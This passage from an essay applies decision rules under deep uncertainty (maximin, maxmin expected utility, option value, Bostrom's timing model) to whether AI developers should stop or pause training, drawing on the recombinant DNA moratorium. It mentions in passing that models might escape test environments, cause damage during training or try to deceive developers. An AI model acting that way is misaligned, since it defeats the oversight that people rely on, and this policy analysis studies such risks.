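Another result, due to Hurwicz, bears on the earlier problem of the coloured books, where equal probabilities gave different answers depending on how we divided the possibilities. To avoid this problem, a rule must rank the options the same way if we relabel the scenarios, or if we merge two scenarios in which each option has the same outcome. Suppose one option yields −1,000 in the first two scenarios and +1,000 in the third, and another yields +1,000 in the first two and −1,000 in the third. If we merge the first two scenarios, each option has one good scenario and one bad one, so the options must be equally good. The number of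 scenarios that end in disaster therefore makes no difference. If the rule also never ranks an option lower for having a better outcome in some scenario, only an option's best and worst outcomes can matter.

In the example, such a rule would ignore the +10 outcome, even though its probability is at least 90 per cent. The blog post's author considers this too restrictive. A commenter on the post suggested that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the middle cases.

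### What the asymmetry adds to a large loss

A large enough loss can justify stopping without any special rule. Suppose the catastrophe in the example is *k* times as bad, a loss of 1,000*k*, and *p* and *q* are still equal. If both are 1 per cent, expected value favours stopping once *k* is above about 2. If both are 0.1 per cent, *k* has to be above about 11. So anyone who thinks extinction would be far worse than any benefit would be good can answer the symmetry objection with an ordinary expected-value calculation. But they need a usable estimate of the probability, and people such as wolajacy, who think that never building superintelligence would be the greater loss, will dispute the stakes.

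Maxmin expected utility can favour stopping even when the stakes are equal. Its recommendation also depends on how wide the forecast ranges are. Suppose better forecasting narrows the ranges for *p* and *q* to between 2.3 and 2.8 per cent without changing their midpoints. The lowest expected value of training rises from −39.5 to about +4.5, so the rule now favours finishing the run. A developer who calculated expected value from the midpoints would get about 9.5 both times.

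This is probably the best formal support for treating unpredictability as a reason to stop, because the same average danger counts for more when the forecast is less precise. But it doesn't show that unpredictability alone is a reason to stop, since a wide forecast favours stopping only if it includes a sufficiently bad outcome. If every possible outcome of a run were worth between 5 and 20, the lowest expected value would be at least 5, however little anyone knew about the odds.

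The rule gets its result by combining the highest defensible chance of catastrophe, 5 per cent, with the lowest defensible chance of an equally large benefit, 0.1 per cent. Someone who isn't averse to uncertainty can fairly ask why the two chances are treated differently when the evidence about both is the same.

The two probabilities may also be linked, because the same ability can often do great harm or great good. If *p* and *q* are unknown but always equal, the lowest expected value of training is 9, and even maxmin expected utility favours training. If *q* is only known to be at least half of *p*, the lowest value is about −15.8, and the rule favours stopping. A developer therefore needs to know how closely the two probabilities are linked, as well as the range for each.

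Minimax regret, another cautious rule, treats the two sides equally. It picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best alternative is smallest. In the example, either training or stopping could leave the developer 1,000 worse off than the other choice would have, so the two options tie. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke prefer this rule for precaution because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

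Hansson disagrees, using the example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but would harm the land animals that drink from it. He values the lake's death at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5, so a failed treatment totals −17. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because −12 is the better worst case. Minimax regret favours treating it, because a failed treatment would be only 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could be 7 worse than a successful treatment. Hansson thinks that taking precautions means avoiding the worst case, so he sides with maximin. On his view, a precaution against AI catastrophe would not have to give missed benefits equal weight, but that is partly a decision about what to call precaution.

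### When stopping has a danger of its own

The analysis so far has set *r*, the chance that stopping itself leads to a catastrophe, to zero. If *r* is above zero, maximin no longer favours either option, because the worst outcome of both is a catastrophe valued at −1,000. The Hurwicz rule favours training for any α above zero, since the worst outcomes are equal and training has the better best outcome. As Manson and Sunstein objected to strong precautionary principles, the mere possibility of catastrophe can't settle a choice between two dangerous options.

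Maxmin expected utility does better because it takes the size of the danger into account. If *r* could be as high as 0.03, the lowest expected value of stopping is −30, which is better than −39.5, so the rule favours stopping. It favours training once the upper limit on *r* passes about 0.04. At 0.05, for example, the lowest expected value of stopping is −50.

As with surprises, only dangers that depend on the decision matter, so *r* should include only the danger that stopping adds, such as the loss of a careful developer's influence on its competitors. For a halt that binds all the leading companies, *r* would have to come from other dangers, such as the illegal training or abuse of power that opponents of a pause feared.

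### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a version of the precautionary principle that applies maximin only under special conditions. He took most of these conditions from John Rawls, who used maximin to argue about justice. Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it, and argued that they should choose rules that make the worst position as good as possible. He called maximin a rule of thumb for unusual situations.

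As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, Gardiner's conditions for using maximin are:

1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any such knowledge is extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

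Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two options. With the first, you either receive $100 or are shot. With the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50. His everyday example is buying insurance, and he thinks climate change also meets the conditions.

AI comes close to meeting the first condition. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein asks whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. But he also thinks regulators can usually defend some limits on a probability, which he calls bounded uncertainty. Limits are sometimes enough to decide whether to ban a technology. If it has costs of $500 million and benefits between $600 million and $500 billion, banning it would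 be a mistake whatever the odds. In the worked example, limits don't settle whether to stop training, because its expected value lies between −39.5 and about +58.5.

Human extinction clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, but a successful break-in to a computer network usually doesn't. So the company in the first section, whose model might pass the network test 80 per cent of the time, would need to explain how break-ins could lead to something much worse.

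The demand for realism excludes far-fetched stories, but it doesn't require a probability. Cyberattacks by AI easily meet it. Human extinction is more contested, but Scher and colleagues can make a reasonable case that the threat is credible by citing persistent faults in existing models and the concerns of many researchers. We can't judge whether a threat is realistic if it comes from abilities that nobody has described, so Gardiner's principle can't support stopping training because of unpredictability unless someone at least describes a kind of danger.

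The hardest condition to meet is that the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Sunstein argues that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In the earlier example of a disease that kills 600,000 people a year, a patient who will die without a new treatment cares a great deal about those gains. A healthy person in a rich country could lose very little from a halt in training. Rawls's choosers don't know which of these people they will be, but real governments and companies make the decision for both.

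Asking for a smaller sacrifice is one way to meet the condition. A two-week pause is a far smaller sacrifice than a permanent ban, and cancelling one run is a smaller sacrifice than stopping the whole industry. But a small sacrifice may remove only a small part of the danger, which again raises Vredenburgh's problem of how many runs to judge together.

Another way is to reinterpret the condition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aldred understands it in terms of incommensurable values, so that no gain can outweigh some very bad outcomes. Even large gains from AI might then not justify risking extinction. That is plausible if the gains are cheaper services or faster economic growth. It is less plausible if they include saving millions of lives, because forgoing them would also mean deaths. A defender could reply that extinction would also end every human project and prevent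 all future lives, but that argument rests mainly on the size of the loss.

The philosopher Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, adds that in Gardiner's core case the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe. A developer that stops alone can't be sure of this while its rivals continue. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, raise a similar objection to using Rawls's reasoning for climate policy. Rawls gave a single chooser two well-defined options, one of which was certain to be acceptable. The world's countries have no single decision-maker and don't know in detail how to run a global energy system without emissions, and strict policies may drive polluting industries elsewhere. A worldwide halt to AI training faces similar problems, though stopping a training run is a much better-defined task than decarbonising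 the world.

Steel also objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If we remove the +1,000 from the example, training yields −1,000 with probability *p* and +10 otherwise. Maximin, minimax regret and maxmin expected utility then all favour stopping. The Hurwicz rule does too unless α is above 0.99, and expected value does unless *p* is below about 1 per cent. Since these rules agree, the case gives us no reason to prefer maximin to the others in harder cases, such as the real dispute about AI, where the possible gains are large.

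People also disagree about whether precaution rests on a single decision rule. *There is no core to precaution* argues that it doesn't, using several precautionary practices in navigation as examples. This seems right as a description of how careful people behave, but a developer with a training run in progress still needs some way to decide whether to stop it.

### Harsanyi's objection and Sunstein's defence

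The economist John Harsanyi thought that maximin was irrational as a general rule, because someone who followed it consistently could never cross a street. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he imagines someone in New York who has to choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, with a very small chance that the plane will crash. Maximin considers only the worst outcome of each choice, and dying in a crash is worse than having a poor job, so the person must stay in New York however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job.

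Harsanyi's basic objection is that maximin lets a single outcome determine the whole decision, no matter how unlikely that outcome is. He accepts that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but only when they are about as good in expected value as the best option. When the two rules differ greatly, he thinks expected value is always the reasonable one.

One reply is that Gardiner's principle doesn't apply when people have reliable probabilities, and we know roughly how often planes crash. Maxmin expected utility also largely avoids the complaint. In the worked example, it favours training once new evidence lowers the upper limit on *p* from 5 per cent to below about 1.1 per cent, even if *q* could still be as low as 0.1 per cent. Plain maximin would favour stopping until the catastrophe was impossible.

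Harsanyi can respond that people should settle on a probability even when the evidence is poor. Milton Friedman went further and, following the statistician Leonard Savage, rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty, because we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. On this view, a developer that finishes the run in the example acts as if *p* exceeds *q* by less than about one percentage point.

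Sunstein accepts that choices reveal such probabilities but denies that this makes them well founded. He points out that we could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers. He borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would think of acting on it. This is a good answer to Friedman. A developer's willingness to continue training is evidence of what it believes, but doesn't show that the belief is justified.

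But deep uncertainty doesn't show that we should use maximin. Hubin (1980) points out that we can refuse to assign equal probabilities under ignorance without accepting maximin, because there are other ways to choose. Sunstein also rejects equal probabilities as arbitrary, and finds that formal work on the axioms has neither ruled maximin out nor shown that rationality requires it.

Sunstein heavily qualifies his own defence of maximin. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but allows that it may make sense when regulators can't assign probabilities. In *‘We simply do not know’*, he suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much we would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option could yield anything from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the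 first option. That makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is important.

This lets regulators do a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities, though they still have to judge how much better or worse each outcome is. For AI, the first question favours precaution, since extinction would be far worse than almost anything else. The second can favour continuing, because stopping could mean losing a great deal. Sunstein concludes that no simple rule settles the hardest cases, but that strong protective measures are reasonable when the odds of a genuine catastrophe are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples and accepts that we might take too many precautions.

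He also argues for humility, because defenders of maximin once used nuclear power and genetically modified crops as leading examples, and he thinks both now look badly out of date. These examples suggest that people can be too quick to judge that the rule's conditions hold, though they don't refute the rule itself.

### Very small probabilities

If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it can determine a decision. This is already a problem for expected value, and maxmin expected utility can make it worse because it uses the most pessimistic estimate in the set. Suppose the catastrophe in the example costs 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, and the range for *q* is unchanged. If the highest defensible value of *p* is one in 100,000, the lowest expected value of training is about +1. If one more expert persuades the developer to allow one in 50,000, it falls to about −9, which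 changes the verdict. Hardly anyone could tell from evidence which limit is right.

Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to a thousand potentially catastrophic hazards with unknown odds, and an equal number of less severe hazards with known odds, some as high as 90 per cent. Removing any hazard is expensive. If the society followed maximin, it could spend everything on the hazards with unknown odds and have nothing left to prevent a very bad outcome that was almost certain.

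The same problem can arise with extremely good but unlikely outcomes, which Sunstein calls miracles. Maxmin expected utility gives miracles much less weight than expected value does, because it uses their lowest defensible probability. If that probability is zero, they don't count at all. This protects people from speculative promises but not from speculative threats. Gardiner's demand for realism is meant to limit those threats, but how well it does so depends largely on how strictly people apply it.

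Some people would avoid the arithmetic by giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe. One such rule rejects whichever option is more likely to lead to a catastrophe, and permits both if they are equally likely to. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that this conflicts with the modest principle that, other things being equal, it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely. Suppose two training plans have the same chance of catastrophe, but the second is more likely to produce a useful medicine. The rule permits either plan, although the second is better.

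A defender could use the medicine as a tie-breaker, and Stewart acknowledges that not everyone will accept the part of the rule about equal chances. But he proves a second impossibility result for a version of the principle without that part. His results don't require precise probabilities or values that people can always compare, so appealing to deep uncertainty alone doesn't avoid them. Maxmin expected utility does avoid the conflict over the medicine, because it still counts the lesser outcomes.

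Sunstein suggests a more flexible approach. In experiments on how to distribute income, most people chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum, rather than maximise the average alone or give absolute priority to the worst off. A developer could similarly seek the greatest benefit while keeping the chance of catastrophe within a fixed limit. It would still have to show that the training run stayed within that limit, which is difficult under deep uncertainty.

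### Steel's proportionality requirement

Critics often argue that a weak precautionary principle is trivial because it means only that uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction. They also argue that a strong one faces Sunstein's objection that it forbids every option. Steel points out that ignoring threats below some level of evidence doesn't answer this objection, because the dangers of a precaution may also be above that level.

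Steel's solution is proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel would first choose a safety target and then use the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

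Suppose a government wants to avoid a catastrophe that kills millions, and it starts with the rule that any action with a scientifically plausible path to such a catastrophe must stop. A frontier training run may well have such a path. But if a single company halts its run, a more reckless rival might take the lead and cause the same kind of catastrophe. If that path is also plausible, the rule forbids halting too, so it can't justify the halt.

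The government could then require stronger evidence, such as tests in which a model succeeded at dangerous tasks. If the evidence of danger from the training run meets the higher standard and the evidence of danger from a halt doesn't, the revised rule can consistently recommend stopping. If both still meet it, the government has to raise the standard again or change the precaution, for example by stopping all the leading companies together. Raising the standard makes the rule rely more on evidence of danger, since a developer with no such test results could continue.

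Consistency is a less precise test than the calculation with *r*. It requires checking whether the danger from a halt reaches the chosen standard, while maxmin expected utility requires comparing how large the two dangers might be. But a government can apply the consistency test without putting numbers on either danger.

Efficiency then limits the precautions the principle can require. If secure isolation or a pause in reinforcement learning would meet the safety target, the developer doesn't have to cancel the whole run. But Steel adds that when people compare the burdens of different precautions, they must not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to keep delaying action, so a developer can't keep training indefinitely while it looks for the least burdensome adequate precaution.

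## Irreversible outcomes and the value of waiting

Rules such as maximin answer the symmetry objection by giving bad outcomes extra weight. Another answer is that extinction is permanent, whereas people can often still get a benefit that is delayed. If a developer waits a year and its model turns out to be safe, people get most of the benefits a year late.

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. A patient who dies during the year of waiting never gets the cure, and a rival might use the time to gain a permanent lead. But waiting is usually easier to undo than going ahead, which is a reason to wait even without being pessimistic about the outcome. Economists have worked out when that reason is a good one.

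### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes when a society should build on wild land. Nobody can restore the wilderness afterwards, and nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. A society that preserves the land can still build later, but if it builds now, anything it later learns about the wilderness's value comes too late to use. Preservation therefore has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

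The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Even someone who cares only about expected value should count it, because it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

We can derive it for a training run. As before, let finishing the run bring a benefit *B* or, with probability *p*, a loss *L*. Suppose that waiting reduces the benefit to *B*′ but exposes a share *s* of disastrous models, which the developer then abandons. The two choices are worth:

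Training now: (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

Waiting: (1 − *p*)*B*′ − (1 − *s*)*pL*

Waiting is better when

*s* · *pL* > (1 − *p*)(*B* − *B*′)

The left side is the option value, which is the expected loss the developer avoids because of what it learns. The right side is the expected loss caused by the delay.

Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of being good, with a value of 100, and a 5 per cent chance of being disastrous, with a value of −1,000. Training it now has an expected value of 95 − 50 = 45. Waiting reduces the value of a good model to 90. If the developer learns nothing while waiting and then trains the model, the expected value is 85.5 − 50 = 35.5. If the developer learns enough to detect every disastrous model, it is 85.5. Waiting reduces the expected benefit by 9.5, and the expected loss from disasters is 50, so waiting is better only if the developer learns to detect more than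 19 per cent of disastrous models.

The 19 per cent threshold assumes no false alarms. If the developer also abandons a share *f* of good models by mistake, waiting has to expose more than 0.19 + 1.71*f* of the disastrous ones. If *f* is a tenth, the threshold rises to about 36 per cent.

Irreversibility matters because it makes the loss so large. If people could reverse the disaster after losing only 100, training now would be worth 95 − 5 = 90. That is better than waiting, even with perfect detection, so the developer should train now and correct any mistake afterwards.

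The chance of disaster affects the result in a less obvious way:

| Chance of disaster | Value of training now | Share of disastrous models that waiting must expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 99% |
| 5% | 45 | 19% |
| 9% | 1 | 10% |
| 20% | −120 | 64% |

When the chance of disaster is low, waiting prevents few disasters, and below about 1 per cent even perfect detection wouldn't justify the delay. When the chance is 20 per cent, the developer's best alternative to waiting is never to train the model, which is worth 0. Waiting then has to expose most of the disastrous models before it is safe enough to train the rest. So waiting is easiest to justify when the developer is close to undecided between training now and never training. Under deep uncertainty, the developer may not know which row of the table applies.

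Unpredictability supports a pause only to the extent that the pause reduces it. If the model will be just as hard to understand in a year, the developer in the example loses 9.5 by waiting and gains nothing. A shorter delay can be worthwhile even if it exposes fewer disastrous models. If the benefit shrinks steadily by 10 over a year, a six-week delay, the length Anthropic announced in 2026, would have to expose only about 2 per cent of them, though it would also give the developer less time to learn about the model.

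The argument favours pausing over cancelling, because a developer that saves a half-trained model can continue training it later. Cancelling is itself hard to reverse if the developer disbands the team and gives up its computers.

### Whether expecting to learn is a reason for caution

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that expecting to learn more about a danger doesn't always justify being more careful in the meantime. The paper considers a product whose use may cause damage in the future, while scientists gradually learn how severe the damage will be. Better information later makes it more valuable to keep options open, but it also lets people adjust their behaviour once they know the truth, which gives them less reason to hold back today.

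People's attitudes to risk determine which effect is stronger. Let *u*(*c*) be the value a person gets from consuming *c*. Absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*u*″/*u*′, measures how much the person dislikes risk, and prudence, *P* = −*u*‴/*u*″, measures how much more they save when their future becomes riskier. In the basic model, the prospect of scientific progress leads to more prevention now only if *P* > 2*A*.

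In a common family of functions, *A* = γ/*c* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition becomes γ < 1. Economists often assume that γ is above one, in which case the prospect of learning weakens the case for prevention now, unless irreversibility or another effect outweighs this. Gollier and Treich later concluded that the effect of irreversibility fits the intuition that more uncertainty calls for more flexibility, but that the intuition has a weak economic basis overall because other effects interfere.

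The result is most relevant to choices that people can adjust by degrees, such as how widely to use AI. It is less reassuring about extinction, because nobody would be left to make adjustments.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models such a gradual choice. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. A disaster damages every sector using the new technology, and some of them can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

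Their numerical example assumes a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will happen at some point, with an average wait of 20 years if it does. Damage is one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a disaster falls from 20 to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 per cent after 40. Adoption should start slowly and speed up. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, it should take about 40 years to reach every sector. If it improves by 3.8 per cent a year, it should take almost 60 years.

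Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the surprising result that a better technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Also, when its benefits grow quickly, most of them lie in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of the total. The result depends on the potential damage being large. If a disaster would destroy less value in a sector than the technology produces there, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

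This is a good argument for adopting AI gradually, but a poor one for stopping training. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so delaying its use doesn't delay its development, whereas halting training would delay AI's development. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger just by letting time pass, which is questionable for AI.

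### Whether waiting or building teaches more

Arrow and Fisher made a similar assumption, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called independent learning because information about the consequences of development arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. If people can learn about those consequences only by developing the land, they learn nothing about them by preserving all of it.

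The economist Joshua Gans applied this point to AI in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). The paper distinguishes lab learning from learning by doing, which requires real-world use. Suppose using an AI system everywhere brings a benefit of 1 a year, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it also causes damage of 4 a year. The first year's expected value is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. If the damage becomes obvious that year and people can withdraw the system, they continue only if it is harmless. That adds an expected 0.7 in the second year, so trying the system is worth 0.5 over the two years. If they can't withdraw it, the two years are worth −0.4.

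When people learn about AI by using it and can reverse course, learning is a reason to adopt it faster. When they can't reverse course, optimists should usually slow down to learn first, while pessimists may have a reason to adopt a little to learn more. Learning in the lab is never a reason to adopt faster, because it doesn't require adoption.

If developers train a model in secure isolation and then test it, they learn in a laboratory about what would happen if they released it. But if training itself is dangerous, they are learning by doing, and the training run might cause the disaster it was supposed to reveal. Nobody can learn about extinction by going through it, though people can learn from smaller accidents with related causes.

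Amodei's objection to the pause proposed in 2023 also concerned how much researchers could learn by waiting. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" and compared studying the alignment of 2023 models (whether they pursue the goals people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With current models to study, Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers use the time well.

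Amodei is probably right that some questions had to wait. Researchers couldn't have learned much about how a model breaks out of a test environment before any model could do it. But they might still have learned a good deal during a pause in 2023. The Future of Life Institute wanted labs to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which didn't require stronger models. Researchers also had more to learn from existing models. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already released.

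The company in the first section could ask Amodei's question about its own run. Suppose it pauses for three months, trains small models by the same method, and compares them with related runs from its archive. If this narrows its forecast for the network test from 5–80 per cent to 5–15 per cent, the pause has been useful. If only further training of the model could narrow the forecast, waiting would have no option value, and the company would have to choose between proceeding in small steps, with tests after each, and giving up the model.

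What a developer learns while waiting also depends on whether its rivals stop. If they continue, it can learn from their accidents, though it may fall behind. A pause by every developer removes both the danger of such accidents and the information they provide.

### The timing of superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for developing superintelligence fairly quickly and pausing late. He compares creating it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

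The analysis considers only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, if all goes well, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choices were to launch it now or never, launching would increase life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

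If safety research reduces the danger over time, it may be better to wait. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate before the launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. Let θ be the rate at which research reduces the chance of catastrophe, which is about 0.105 for a fall of 10 per cent each year. Maximising expected years of life leads to a simple rule, which is to launch once the chance of catastrophe is no higher than

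(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + θ)

If the danger falls by 10 per cent a year, this threshold is about 19 per cent. If it falls by 50 per cent a year, the threshold is about 3 per cent, because each extra month of waiting reduces the danger more. So if the danger starts at 20 per cent, the best delay is about eight months in the slower case and 2.6 years in the faster one. If the danger falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch at once. As in the simple example, danger is a reason to wait only if waiting reduces it.

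Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then study the system itself. He calls this rapid progress a "safety windfall". In one scenario, research reduces the danger at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about the first four months, at 25 per cent for another year, and much more slowly afterwards. The best pause in scenarios like this usually lasts months or a few years. It can even be worthwhile to build the system sooner and then pause before deploying it widely, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

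Another version of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds tests of a system whose safety is uncertain. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date. Testing sometimes shortens the average wait. In one scenario, the wait falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years, though the average danger at launch rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

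Under this plan, the developer would build the unpredictable system and then pause to study it, which is almost the opposite of stopping training because a system is unpredictable. The plan makes sense if the developer can hold the finished system securely. But the theoretical model assumes that the catastrophe happens at launch, so it leaves out the possibility that the system escapes or does serious damage during training or testing. A developer that can't rule this out has a reason to pause earlier, even if it would learn more slowly.

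The numbers also depend heavily on whose interests count and how much people value the distant future. If the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent and safety research makes no progress, launching immediately is best in the basic model, but never launching is best if people discount future years of life by 3 per cent a year. Bostrom notes that even very long delays can be best if we count future generations and the delay makes extinction less likely. Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

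### The recombinant DNA moratorium

People can stop research because of a conjectured danger, learn something and start again, as biologists did in the best-known scientific moratorium. In the early 1970s, they found ways to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and joining the DNA of tumour viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. The scientists feared that such bacteria might spread and make people ill, but they acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated these hazards.

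Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safeguards for experiments judged more dangerous. One safeguard was to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. The conference advised against the most dangerous experiments for the time being. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, as evidence accumulated that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

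This case is a counterexample to the claim that only concrete signs of danger can justify stopping. The delay was short and sacrificed little, while the imagined harm was large. In the worked example, if waiting reduced the benefit only from 100 to 99, it would need to expose only 1.9 per cent of disastrous models to be worthwhile.

But the moratorium gives weaker support for stopping on the grounds of unpredictability alone. Berg and his colleagues described particular experiments and explained how those experiments might cause harm, while other research continued. Most of the reassuring evidence also came after the work resumed. The pause was useful mainly because it gave scientists time to agree on how to contain the experiments, so that they could learn about the remaining risks more safely.

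AI developers could use a pause in a similar way, to build better isolation and agree on tests, but they would find it harder than the biologists did. The moratorium covered a fairly small research community with little commercial investment at stake. AI developers would also have to work out whether a model was trying to deceive them before they could contain it, which was not a concern with bacteria.

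### Whether a stop could become permanent

Waiting has option value only if people can later decide to go ahead. Bostrom warns that a moratorium meant to be brief could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. Katja Grace thinks that an extremely long halt is unlikely and that stopping too little is the far greater danger.

Suppose that the pause in the example has a chance *z* of becoming permanent, in which case the model is worth 0. If the pause would expose every disastrous model, it is still better than training now as long as *z* is below about 47 per cent. If it would expose half of them, the limit is about 26 per cent, and if it would expose a quarter, about 6 per cent. So the more people expect to learn from a pause, the greater the chance of permanence they can accept. This may explain part of the disagreement,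 since Grace's opponents could agree with her that permanence is unlikely and still think the pause isn't worth the risk if they expect to learn little from it.

The risk that a stop becomes permanent also depends on who stops. Bostrom points out that when a leading company pauses alone, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and a tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country. The stops that are most effective against a dangerous competitor are therefore also the least likely to end on their own.

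A stop is easier to end if people agree beforehand on how to resume. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, distinguishes two approaches in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He calls simply halting further progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps once they are safe enough "green-lighting". He thinks green-lighting would be hard to arrange internationally, since countries might have to share algorithms and other secrets to judge one another's safety work. A halt without an agreement on how to resume is simpler, but it leaves that decision to the politics of the time.

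The biologists' 1974 letter had the advantage of calling for a conference, so researchers could expect a decision within months. A developer or government could similarly set a date for reviewing a pause and state what it hopes to learn by then. If it has learned nothing by that date, the option-value argument for continuing the pause weakens, though there may still be other reasons not to train the model.

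### Whether the power to stop could disappear

People may also lose the option to stop training later. If governments let training continue now because they expect to stop it when the danger becomes clear, they are relying on still being able to do so. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how they could lose that ability.

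Most AI computing power is now in a few large data centres, and very few factories make the most advanced chips, so governments could find and monitor most of the hardware. This could become harder if chips spread more widely or developers learn to train large models across many small sites. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a run needs. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A run that takes 10,000 chips today would then take about 1,100 in two years at the slowest rate, which inspectors might find, or about three at the fastest, which they would have little chance of finding.

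Training a dangerous model could itself be irreversible. A model that needs tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and the weights of the largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Normal training already makes many copies of the weights. Even if a developer deleted them all, it would have no reliable way to prove this to a rival country. Barnett therefore argues that preventing the training of a catastrophically dangerous model is much easier than controlling the model afterwards.

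Bostrom's plan to build the system first and pause afterwards faces a serious difficulty, because nobody can verifiably remove the danger that a finished model poses. A company might be able to keep the model secure while studying it, but other governments would have to trust that it had done so. The safety gains from the pause would also have to be large enough to compensate for this danger.

Barnett classifies the losses by how easily they could be reversed. Algorithmic progress and the creation or release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. The spread of hardware and society's growing dependence on AI are difficult to reverse. Companies' political influence and countries' refusal to allow inspections are reversible. Nobody knows how far any of these trends can go before restraint becomes impossible, so Barnett recommends acting early instead of waiting for clearer signals.

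But Barnett recommends measures short of a halt, including tracking chips, developing ways to monitor their use, requiring companies to report their models' abilities, and negotiating with China. Carlsmith similarly considers the case quite strong for "building the brakes", which means giving people the option to restrain AI if they get stronger evidence that they need to. Brakes have dangers too, and he especially worries that international restraint could concentrate power.

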